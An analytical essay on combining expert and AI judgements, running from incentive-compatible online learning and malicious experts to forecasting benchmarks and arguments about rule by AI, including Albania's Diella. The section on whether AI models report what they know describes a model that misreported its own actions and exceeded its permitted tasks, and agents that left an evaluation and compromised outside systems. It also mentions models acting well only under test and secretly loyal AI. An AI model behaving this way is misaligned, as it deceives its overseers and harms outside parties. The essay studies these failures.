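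Experts may care more about their share of the total weight than about the weight itself, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. This can give them a reason to vote against their own judgement, even in a simple choice between two options. Suppose eleven members have equal weights, every mistake halves a member's weight, and ten of them are about to vote for A. The eleventh thinks B has a 45 per cent chance of being right. Voting for A leaves this member's share at 1/11, or 9.1 per cent, whatever happens. Voting for B raises it to 16.7 per cent if B is right and lowers it to 4.8 per cent if B is wrong. The average is 10.1 per cent, so the member can expect a larger share by voting for B, despite thinking A is more likely to be right.

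Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, solve this problem for experts who look only one decision ahead. Their algorithm treats each expert's share of the weight as money with which to bet against the others. After every decision it sets

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − average loss)],

where η is a small number and the average counts each expert in proportion to their share. An expert's new share now falls in a straight line with their own loss, so honesty is best if the loss is a proper scoring rule. In the example with eleven members, the lone dissenter would gain as much by being right as they would lose by being wrong, and should vote for B only if B is more likely than A.

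The algorithm's regret for N experts and T decisions is at most 2√(T ln N). With 100 experts and 10,000 decisions, this bound is 429, compared with 152 for Hedge with honest experts. Freeman and colleagues also tested the algorithm on forecasts of American football games, and its regret was almost identical to that of ordinary multiplicative weights. Both algorithms received the same reports, so the test measured how much the truthful rule increases regret, but not the benefit of more honest forecasts.

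The guarantee is much weaker if the group sees only the report of the expert it follows. The limit on regret becomes 2(4T)^(2/3) × (N ln N)^(1/3), or about 4,700 for five experts and 10,000 decisions. With 100 experts, the limit exceeds the number of decisions, so the guarantee is useless. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) shows that this algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3), however the group sets it up.

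An expert who cares about later influence may still gain by lying under the one-step algorithm, though Freeman and colleagues found only negligible gains in their examples. They also described a method that is truthful for such forward-looking experts, but could not prove that its regret stays small. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) proved this for a related truthful method in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. Before each decision, their algorithm draws one expert at random for each past round. That expert receives a penalty point with a probability that rises from ½ to ¾ as their loss in that round increases. The group then follows the expert with the fewest points. A dishonest report can only raise an expert's expected loss, and therefore their risk of a penalty point.

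For N experts and T decisions, the regret is at most of order √(TN) log T. With 100 experts and 10,000 decisions, √(TN) is 1,000, which must still be multiplied by log T and a constant. This limit grows much faster with the number of experts than Hedge's does, and Komiyama and colleagues suspect that this is unavoidable for any method that is truthful for forward-looking experts. Their proof that experts report honestly also requires each expert to believe that the rounds are independent.

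### Experts who want the group to fail

None of these methods makes an expert honest who values a wrong decision more than future influence. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) models a simple version of this case with two experts. One is honest and right with probability μ. The other always knows the right answer and wants the group to lose as much as possible. The group updates an expert's weight by a fixed factor after each of that expert's mistakes, and its loss on each decision is the share of total weight held by experts who gave the wrong answer.

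*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) shows that a malicious expert can do more damage by adapting to events than by fixing a plan in advance. With a fixed plan, the group's average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as if it had followed the honest expert alone, where μ is the probability that the honest expert is right.

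Suppose the honest expert is right 90 per cent of the time and both experts start with half the weight. Each mistake halves an expert's weight, and the group then rescales the weights to sum to one. The malicious expert lies whenever the weights are equal. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's weight falls to a third. The malicious expert then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which makes the weights equal again, and goes back to lying. The group's long-run average loss is 0.115, compared with 0.100 if it followed the honest expert alone. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy by the malicious expert can raise the average loss above 1 − μ², where μ is the honest expert's accuracy, or 0.19 here.

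The group can protect itself by making its adjustments smaller over time. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of the decision, the average loss returns to 1 − μ in the long run. The bound that Bayraktar and colleagues use then limits the expected total loss over 10,000 decisions to at most 1,118, of which 1,000 comes from the honest expert's mistakes. If the group instead halved an expert's weight after every mistake, the strategy just described would cause a total loss of about 1,150.

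This protection depends on having an honest expert to fall back on and assumes that all decisions are equally important. A malicious expert can tell the truth for years and then lie once, when the stakes are highest. The lie adds at most one mistake to the total, which any of these regret bounds allows. If that decision matters as much as a thousand others, the group has to allow for losses a thousand times as large, and the standard regret bound rises by the same factor.

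### Whether AI models report what they know

The models of biased advice apply to AI panels if an AI model's training leads it to pursue something other than what its users want. A panel of copies of that model would then resemble experts who share a bias, and their agreement would not be evidence of honesty. Letting the members talk may make the problem worse. In the debates among small language models described earlier, confident but mistaken judges may have persuaded others to abandon correct verdicts, and a dishonest member could presumably do the same.

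A recent case suggests that a model can become more capable without its reports becoming more reliable. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for instructions.

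Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. If these two aims conflict, training that makes a model more persistent may also make it more likely to exceed its instructions.

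Suppose a new model knows the right answer 99 per cent of the time, up from 95 for the old model, but misreports it in 6 per cent of cases, up from 1. Effective competence falls from 0.941 to 0.931, yet the new model would score higher on a test that measured only knowledge.

The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra give no such rates. They concern how a model carries out tasks and describes its own actions, which may not predict how honestly it would judge between two options. They also don't show that the model had a stable aim of its own. It may have misreported its actions because training rewarded apparent success. Either cause would have the same effect on the accuracy of a group that relies on the model's reports, but the remedy may differ. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will look for the cause, train the model to behave correctly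 and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

OpenAI detected these problems before release, so testing can reveal some kinds of misalignment. Tests are less informative about a model that behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested, just as a good record on minor questions is weak evidence about an expert who is dishonest only on important ones. Other failures were discovered only after they had affected outsiders. Digital Trends describes OpenAI agents that left a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised external accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to complete their assignment and caused harm without any evident wish to do so. Engadget also quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

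## How accurate one AI decider must be to replace a vote

An AI decider is a single AI system that makes a decision no vote can overrule. This is the expert rule with an AI as the expert, so the same formulas apply. The AI is better than a vote if it is right more often than the majority. The standard is higher if the group could instead keep voting and count the AI as one member. People's votes then add nothing only if the AI's odds of being right exceed the combined odds of everyone who might oppose it.

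### High competence is not enough

Suppose an AI decider has competence 0.999 and would replace 1,001 voters with competence 0.6. A lead of eighteen votes among them outweighs the AI. If the voters err independently, the right option leads by about 200 votes on average, and the majority errs less than once in ten billion decisions, compared with once in a thousand for the AI.

If voters make mistakes independently and each is right 60% of the time, it takes 133 of them for a majority vote to be more accurate than an AI that is right 99% of the time, and 235 if the AI is right 99.9% of the time. Many parliaments are larger than that. The case for an AI decider on accuracy therefore depends on the group being small, on its members being little better than chance or worse, or on their making the same mistakes.

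| Group the AI would replace | Accuracy of its majority |
|---|---|
| 1,001 independent voters at 0.6 | Above 0.9999999999 |
| 11 independent voters at 0.6 | 0.753 |
| 1,001 independent voters at 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 1,001 independent voters at 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 1,001 voters at 0.6, worth ten independent votes | About 0.73 |

A little dependence between voters greatly changes the last row. If the average correlation between two voters' errors is just under 0.1, the effective number of votes falls from 1,001 to ten. The expected lead is then equivalent to two independent votes instead of 200, and an AI with competence 0.75 would probably be more accurate than the whole electorate. Ten independent voters who all agree have odds of 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, of being right, so an AI with competence above 0.983 should prevail even against them. These figures are approximate, because crowds with the same effective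 number of votes can differ in accuracy.

### Four arrangements on one panel

A group can also keep the vote and add the AI to it. The table compares four arrangements for nine people with competence 0.7 and one AI whose errors are independent of theirs. In the last column, the people all copy one of the nine on a random tenth of the questions and judge independently on the rest, but the group does not know this and keeps the usual log-odds weights.

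| Arrangement | AI at 0.95, independent people | AI at 0.99, independent people | AI at 0.95, people sometimes copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| Majority of the nine people | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Weighted vote that includes the AI | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| AI decides unless all nine people object | 0.952 | 0.990 | 0.927 |

With independent people and an AI whose competence is 0.95, the weighted vote works best. Seven of the nine people can overrule the AI, which prevents more than a third of its mistakes. If the AI's competence rises to 0.99, it takes eight people to overrule it, and letting them do so raises accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Above 0.9995, the AI's choice should stand even if all nine people disagree with it.

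Letting people overrule the AI only when they all object seems cautious, but it does little good when they are independent and the most harm when they sometimes copy. Nine independent people who agree have odds of about 2,050 to 1. On the panel with copying, unanimity usually means that eight people copied the ninth, and the odds are only 3.5 to 1, well below the AI's 19 to 1. A group that understood this would let seven or eight objectors overrule the AI but ignore nine, and would be right with probability 0.965. (If the AI might also be misaligned, the group should use its effective competence, which gives objectors more influence.)

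### When human votes still add accuracy

Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if people are right more often than the AI in the cases where they overrule it, whatever their average accuracy over all cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of items, individual people on 75.1 per cent and the majority of several people on 80.6 per cent. On the items where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people 71.3 per cent. Sending those items to people and leaving the rest to the AI was significantly more accurate than using the AI alone. This method works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

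In another arrangement, one person and the AI judge independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds that this is a promising alternative to a majority of three people if the AI is at least about as accurate as the average person, and if people's errors are less correlated with the AI's than with one another's. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI. If each person has competence 0.7, the AI has 0.8 and all judge independently, accuracy is 0.826, compared with 0.800 for the AI alone and 0.784 for three people, and the second person has to judge only 38 per cent of cases. With the same people, an AI with competence above 0.845 does better alone. If the AI's competence is 0.95, two people would need competence above 0.81 to improve on it.

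People and AI share many errors, though fewer than two AI models do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of items and the AI on 65.3 per cent. At least one of the two was right on about 78 per cent of items, compared with the 87 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. People more often corrected the AI on questions about deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and the AI more often corrected people on questions about bias and fairness. Even so, the study's methods for choosing between the two answers improved little on the accuracy of the better source.

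People are also getting fewer opportunities to help on some tests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on six sets of questions, including graduate-level science, the AI was right and people wrong far more often than the reverse. On another set, about detecting hidden threats, the AI and people rarely made mistakes on the same items. The AI was better at technical threats and people were better at social manipulation, so a group could assign each kind of threat to whoever is better at it.

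### Experiments on people working with AI

The largest review of such experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations of performance. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review of 370 comparisons that mostly involved older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

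On average, then, a person working with the AI is less accurate than the better of the two working alone. The estimate may exaggerate the loss, because the better performer is identified only from the results. The new review also used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data, and its authors checked only thirty papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, and combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work.

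These experiments do not test a weighted vote, because no formula sets how much weight the AI's advice gets. A person sees the AI's answer and then decides, and can reject good advice or accept bad advice. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), for example, people who forecast alone had an average error of 14.7, and the AI alone had 5.5. People who mostly passed on the AI's forecasts had an error of 10.4, and those who used it to check a guess they had already made had 31.7. The last group had only nine people, so its figure is very uncertain.

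Combining independent judgements can improve accuracy. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, which covers more than 2,000 written medical cases, mixed groups of doctors and language models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of doctors and groups of models. The diagnoses were open-ended, and pooling can help more with those than with a choice between two options.

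### AI against the best human forecasters

Many government and business decisions depend on predictions, so forecasting tests are probably the closest available evidence of how accurate an AI decider would be on such questions. A model cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are made.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best language models and extrapolated that the models would catch up in November 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several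 systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. It points out that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

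The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests that include current human forecasts. On 5 September 2026, an AI won its seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning AI took its developer less than 150 hours to build. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked only four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

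A stricter test compares ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, with the ten AI systems that did best on a separate set of questions. Each team's forecast is the median or average of its members' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the AI team trailed by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions (95 per cent interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead), after trailing by 20 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 0.26 points in the summer, a gap that was also far from significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

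The human and AI teams roughly tied in these results, and the AI side also gained from pooling. The best AI system in the spring scored 4.51 points below the professionals when it forecast alone, while teams of two to ten systems were about 2 points behind, though the difference could be chance. The leading system on ForecastBench also combines several models. An AI decider built this way would contain a panel, so the limits on panels of similar models would apply to it.

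Some AI forecasts may also depend on people for their accuracy. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price acts as the crowd's probability. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, finds that none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat the price they were shown, after allowing for the number of tests. A system that copies the price is as accurate as the market while the market exists, but it could not replace the people whose bets set the price.

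Copying would also make a combined forecast less useful. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between people's errors and a language model's on ForecastBench questions under one prompting method. Adding the model's forecasts to the recalibrated human forecasts did not reduce the error.

### From a forecasting score to a competence

A calibrated forecaster's Brier score sets bounds on its competence, the probability that it picks the right option. If it gives the less likely option a probability m and picks the other, its chance of being wrong is m and its expected Brier score is m(1 − m). Since m is at most one half, this score lies between m/2 and m. Over many questions, the error rate therefore lies between the Brier score and twice that score.

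The Forecasting Research Institute gives one leading model a score of 0.102 in October 2025. If that model was calibrated, its competence on such questions was between about 0.80 and 0.90. Superforecasters led by 0.017 points, and a score that much lower corresponds to a competence between 0.83 and 0.92. These ranges are rough because the institute adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. A model that equalled the best human forecasters would therefore still be far below a competence of 0.999. A majority vote of nine independent people, each with a competence of 0.7, would have a competence within or close to the same range as such a model.

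Part of this competence also requires no judgement. In the spring contest, 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions had the answer "no", so a system that always predicted "no" would have had an accuracy of 0.67. A group that already uses such base rates as its starting odds should not count them again in the AI's weight.

### Why a test may not give the competence needed

Showing that an AI has very high competence also requires a long test. If an AI answers all 99 questions of a contest correctly, the result supports only the claim that its competence is above 0.97, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To support a competence above 0.999 at the same level, it would have to answer about 3,000 independent questions without a mistake.

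Errors in the answer key also limit how well a test can measure competence. Suppose the key to a test with two options is wrong on 5 per cent of the questions. An infallible AI would score 95 per cent, and an AI with competence 0.99 would score 94.1 per cent. An AI that had learned the key's mistakes during training could score 100 per cent while being right only 95 per cent of the time. Adding more questions does not correct this, so the test cannot distinguish an AI that is good enough to decide alone from one that is not.

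The questions on a test may also differ from the decisions a group has to make. A government choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if it adopts the policy and if it does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The best human and AI forecasters have also both underestimated AI progress year after year, and adding human votes to the AI's would not correct that shared error.

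Suppose an AI's competence is 0.99 on the kinds of question in its test and 0.7 on the other fifth of its decisions. Its overall competence is then 0.932, so it makes about seven times as many mistakes as a group would expect from the test score. If the group can recognise the unfamiliar questions and leaves them to a majority vote of nine independent people, each with competence 0.7, overall accuracy rises to 0.972. This is a reason to test an AI separately on each kind of decision before choosing which kinds to leave to people.

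For some decisions, nobody ever learns the right answer. A central bank that raises interest rates sees what follows, but not what would have followed if it had left them alone, so the outcome alone does not show whether the choice was right. For forecasts that look decades ahead, the results come too late to help choose a decider now. In these cases, any estimate of the AI's competence is extrapolated from other questions.

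Simulations can supply some of the missing answers. Astral Codex Ten describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see the effect of that decision directly. They can also compare how well AI systems handle ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the game. It is uncertain how well this comparison carries over to real policy, since no one can replay an actual economy to check.

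## Whether greater accuracy justifies rule by one AI system

An AI system that was right more often than any vote would still need a justification for deciding on other people's behalf. The members of a firm or a club can agree to follow whoever is most accurate, and anyone who dislikes this can leave. Citizens cannot easily leave a state, which can tax or imprison them whether or not they agree. Who is most often right is therefore a separate question from what justifies such power, although some philosophers think that greater accuracy does much to justify it.

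### The argument for rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. He claims that some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them. He adds that most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn more, because one vote almost never changes the result. His moral premise is that people have a right not to be governed incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan compares an electorate to a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts. The defendant has good reason to reject that verdict, even if most jurors agreed on it. An election also binds people who voted the other way, so in Brennan's view they too can demand a competent decision. He concludes that if some form of epistocracy works better than democracy, states should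 adopt it.

Poorly informed individuals can still form a competent majority, as they did in the American election surveys that Miller analysed, so the premise about voters' knowledge is not enough by itself. Brennan answers that voters tend to err in the same direction on economics and similar subjects, and that adding voters does not remove errors of this kind.

The moral premise is also too weak to justify rule by an AI. A defendant can demand a competent jury, but not the most accurate jury in the country. Similarly, a parliament that is competent enough already respects its citizens' right to competent decisions, and that right is no reason to replace it with an AI that has a better record. The argument for AI rule depends on the further claim that a state should always use whichever procedure gives the best results. Brennan accepts something close to this, but many of his critics do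 not.

None of Brennan's own proposals puts one person in charge. He discusses giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge, which amounts to weighted majority rule with very rough weights. He also discusses a council of experts that can veto laws but not make them. Under another proposal, the "simulated oracle", everyone votes and takes a test, and the government estimates what the same public would have chosen if it had been well informed.

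### From epistocracy to AI technocracy

Henrik Skaugen Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist, extends the argument to AI in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He observes that AI already outperforms people at some tasks that require strategic reasoning and the analysis of large amounts of data, and thinks that few activities require these more than politics. He then assumes that an AI can form better policies than people and considers five objections to letting it govern. Two are that political participation is part of a good human life and that government is not legitimate without it. The others are that machines are not moral beings, that their decisions are not transparent and that nobody can hold them to account. Sætra concludes that none of these defeats the proposal if people still choose society's basic goals and there are mechanisms for control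 and backup.

If people set an AI's goals and can switch it off, they can overrule it, so it is not an AI decider in the full sense. Sætra's argument therefore supports delegating policy to an AI, but not giving up the power to end that delegation. He also assumes that the AI is better at making policy, while the available tests mostly cover forecasts and other questions with known answers.

### Being right and being in charge

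David Estlund, an American philosopher, objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right does not give anyone a right to be obeyed. A doctor who knows which treatment a patient needs still may not force it on a patient who refuses. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. In his view, political power must be justifiable to every citizen with a reasonable outlook, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. Even if a test for expertise looks fair, the people who pass it may share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good.

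Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others, not that knowledge gives anyone authority. He can add that a majority also gives orders to a minority, so democrats too must explain what gives voters authority. Estlund answers that equal votes don't require anyone to accept a neighbour as the better judge, and that democracy does better than chance and better than the other arrangements that all reasonable people could accept.

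Rule by an AI system, unlike rule by human experts, ranks no citizen above another, since they all lose their votes. But somebody has to choose the system, its training and the test that certifies it, and reasonable people can disagree about these choices as much as about human experts. Whoever makes them gains power that everyone else lacks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a few people could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. A good record on ordinary decisions would not rule out such loyalty, just as it would not prove that a human expert shares the group's aims.

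### Decisions that people cannot follow or contest

The philosopher John Danaher calls government by algorithm "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in decisions and understand the reasons for them. An algorithm can undermine both even while it improves the results. Danaher distinguishes hidden data collection from opacity, which arises when the reasoning is too complex for people to follow, and he considers opacity the harder problem. Refusing to use such systems would give up their benefits, and he doubts that human review or closer partnership with machines would solve the problem.

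If an official rejects a company's bid for a public contract, the company can ask for reasons and appeal to someone who can assess them, but if an AI rejects it, the only full explanation may be a calculation with billions of terms. A defender of AI government can reply that people's stated reasons are not always their real ones and that many juries give no reasons at all. An auditor can also test an AI in a way that is impossible with an official, by submitting the same bid again with only the company's name changed and seeing whether the result changes.

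This reply resolves only part of the worry, because repeated tests can show which features of a bid affected the result but not whether those features should matter. The company also needs someone with the power to reverse a wrong decision, and by definition nobody has that power when an AI is the decider.

### Many minds and disputed values

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that inclusive deliberation followed by a majority vote is likely to produce better political decisions than rule by a few. She relies partly on the Hong–Page theorem, which has little bearing on votes between two options. She also argues, independently of the theorem, that because nobody knows which problems a country will face, nobody can pick in advance the few people competent to solve them. For example, a farmer may notice an effect of a water law that no ministry had considered.

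An AI may cover far more subjects than any small group of human experts, and it can draw on whatever farmers have written down. This weakens Landemore's argument but doesn't refute it. Tests measure an AI's competence only on the questions someone thought to ask, and running the same model many times doesn't correct the errors it makes on every run. Her argument is therefore strongest for new problems. For frequent, familiar decisions whose outcomes people can check, an AI's record is much better evidence of its competence.

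Other political choices have no right answer until somebody decides what matters. Suppose a safety programme would prevent 40 deaths a year and cost €600 million more than the alternative. It is the better choice if preventing a death is worth more than €15 million. An AI could predict both figures perfectly and still be unable to determine whether it is, because that question has no correct answer until somebody decides how much preventing a death matters. If the right option is the one that a vast electorate would favour, as Shapley and Grofman suggest, an honest vote of a whole nation is right almost automatically, and an AI could at best predict its result.

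The usual reply is that people should choose the aims and the AI should choose the means. This suits a decision with one clear aim, such as finding the fastest route for an ambulance. But most policies affect several aims, so the AI needs to know how much weight to give each against the others. In a public tender, for instance, whoever sets the weights for price and quality largely determines who wins. People could set these weights themselves, but they would have to revise them whenever a policy affected something they had not considered.

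### When the same error recurs

A government makes the same kinds of decision repeatedly, so its ability to correct mistakes also affects how many mistakes it makes. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political theorists should ask less about who ought to rule and more about how people can remove bad rulers without violence.

Suppose a government faces a hundred kinds of decision, each of which arises once per round. An AI that nobody can remove has the wrong policy on five of them and repeats those errors every round. A group starts with the wrong policy on twenty, but each time one of these policies fails, the group has a 20 per cent chance of noticing and permanently switching to the right one. The last column shows an AI that also starts with five wrong policies, but whose mistakes people can correct at the same rate as the group corrects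 its own.

| Rounds | Total errors, AI that nobody can correct | Total errors, group that corrects itself | Total errors, AI that people can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 89 | 22 |
| 20 | 100 | 99 | 25 |
| 100 | 500 | 100 | 25 |

The group makes fewer errors per round than the AI that people cannot correct from the eighth round, and fewer in total from the twentieth. But the AI that people can correct does better than the group throughout. The example therefore counts against making any decider, AI or human, irremovable, but not against using an accurate AI.

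The result also depends on how well the group corrects its mistakes. If it notices a failure only one time in a hundred, it needs nearly 400 rounds to catch up. If it also abandons right policies by mistake more than about once in 95 occasions, it never catches up. Real electorates make both kinds of error, since voters often can't tell which policy caused an outcome and sometimes abandon a good one. If a single mistake would be irreversible, accuracy the first time is what matters, and the AI errs on 5 per cent of decisions while the group errs on 20 per cent. However, giving an AI power that nobody can take back is also an irreversible decision, and the group has to make it with its own lower accuracy.

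Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how one error can recur. From the mid-2010s, it compared welfare payments with tax records by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which they were entitled to benefits. The scheme used a formula far simpler than current AI and raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2019, during a court case, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. People could not have brought that case if an AI system had made the decisions with no courts above it.

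### AI systems in public office

The best-known attempt to give an AI public office is Albania's Diella. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the state's online services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* described a system that would take all decisions on public tenders. Rama based his case for it more on honesty than on skill. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which summarizes a report by El País, quotes him calling Albania a nation of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. In the same article he narrows the promise, saying the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions.

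People kept control from the start. According to Tirana Times (2025), the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for the new minister. A year later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reported that Diella had no staff or budget of its own and that the government had never named anyone as legally responsible for its decisions. The head of the public procurement agency had told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and officials had only just drafted its technical specifications. An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella made decisions autonomously.

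Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built and runs Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of the investigation, and at that point no court had convicted anyone. The case still exposes a weakness in the original promise, because the people who supply a program's data and maintain it have relatives they could favor, even though the program has none.

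Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella, and the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports the court's view that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that the court, in reasons published on 9 November, found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. The court did not examine the merits of the complaint. Two dissenting judges thought it should have, arguing that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions.

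The same month, Rama presented a new model of central procurement. The government's Media and Information Agency, in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that work on the new electronic system was only about to begin and that people would still make the decisions. Diella is to help with technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. These stages include many of the choices about price and quality that determine who wins, so Diella could have a large influence even if it only assists.

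Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* says that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the United Arab Emirates cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Its task is to analyse their decisions and advise them, but only the human members vote.

Elsewhere, people have stood for election as representatives of an AI. Steve Endacott, a businessman, ran for the British parliament in 2024 as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. He would have held the seat himself and voted as the system's users directed. In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He lost the primary. In all these cases people made the decisions or would have had the legal power to make them, so none shows how well an AI would govern.

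### Between advice and full control

The most limited arrangement is to let an AI advise and leave the decision to people. The Albanian court's reasoning supports this, since the official with the legal power to decide remains responsible. In practice, however, advice can become a decision. If an AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the official overrules it in only 1 per cent, at least four fifths of its errors take effect. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the state through many small steps of this kind, without any AI seizing power. People also sometimes reject good advice, as experiments have shown.

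A second possibility is for the AI to decide while people keep a veto. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the court's conditions for using AI in public administration, which include human oversight and the power to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. The value of a veto depends largely on who holds it. Officials who profit from rigged tenders would use it where the AI was right. Losing bidders have the opposite interest, and Rama now says they will be able to check the whole process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That would meet part of Danaher's objection, if bidders who find a mistake can also get the decision changed.

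The AI can also be the one that holds the veto, as the experts do in Brennan's council. Suppose a parliament passes 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of harmful ones, and an AI with competence 0.95 can block proposals but not make them. If their errors are independent, the share of harmful proposals that become law falls from 20 to 1 per cent, and the share of good ones falls from 80 to 76 per cent. The AI can't impose a policy of its own, but its veto protects existing policy, which is dangerous when that policy is harmful or when an emergency requires action.

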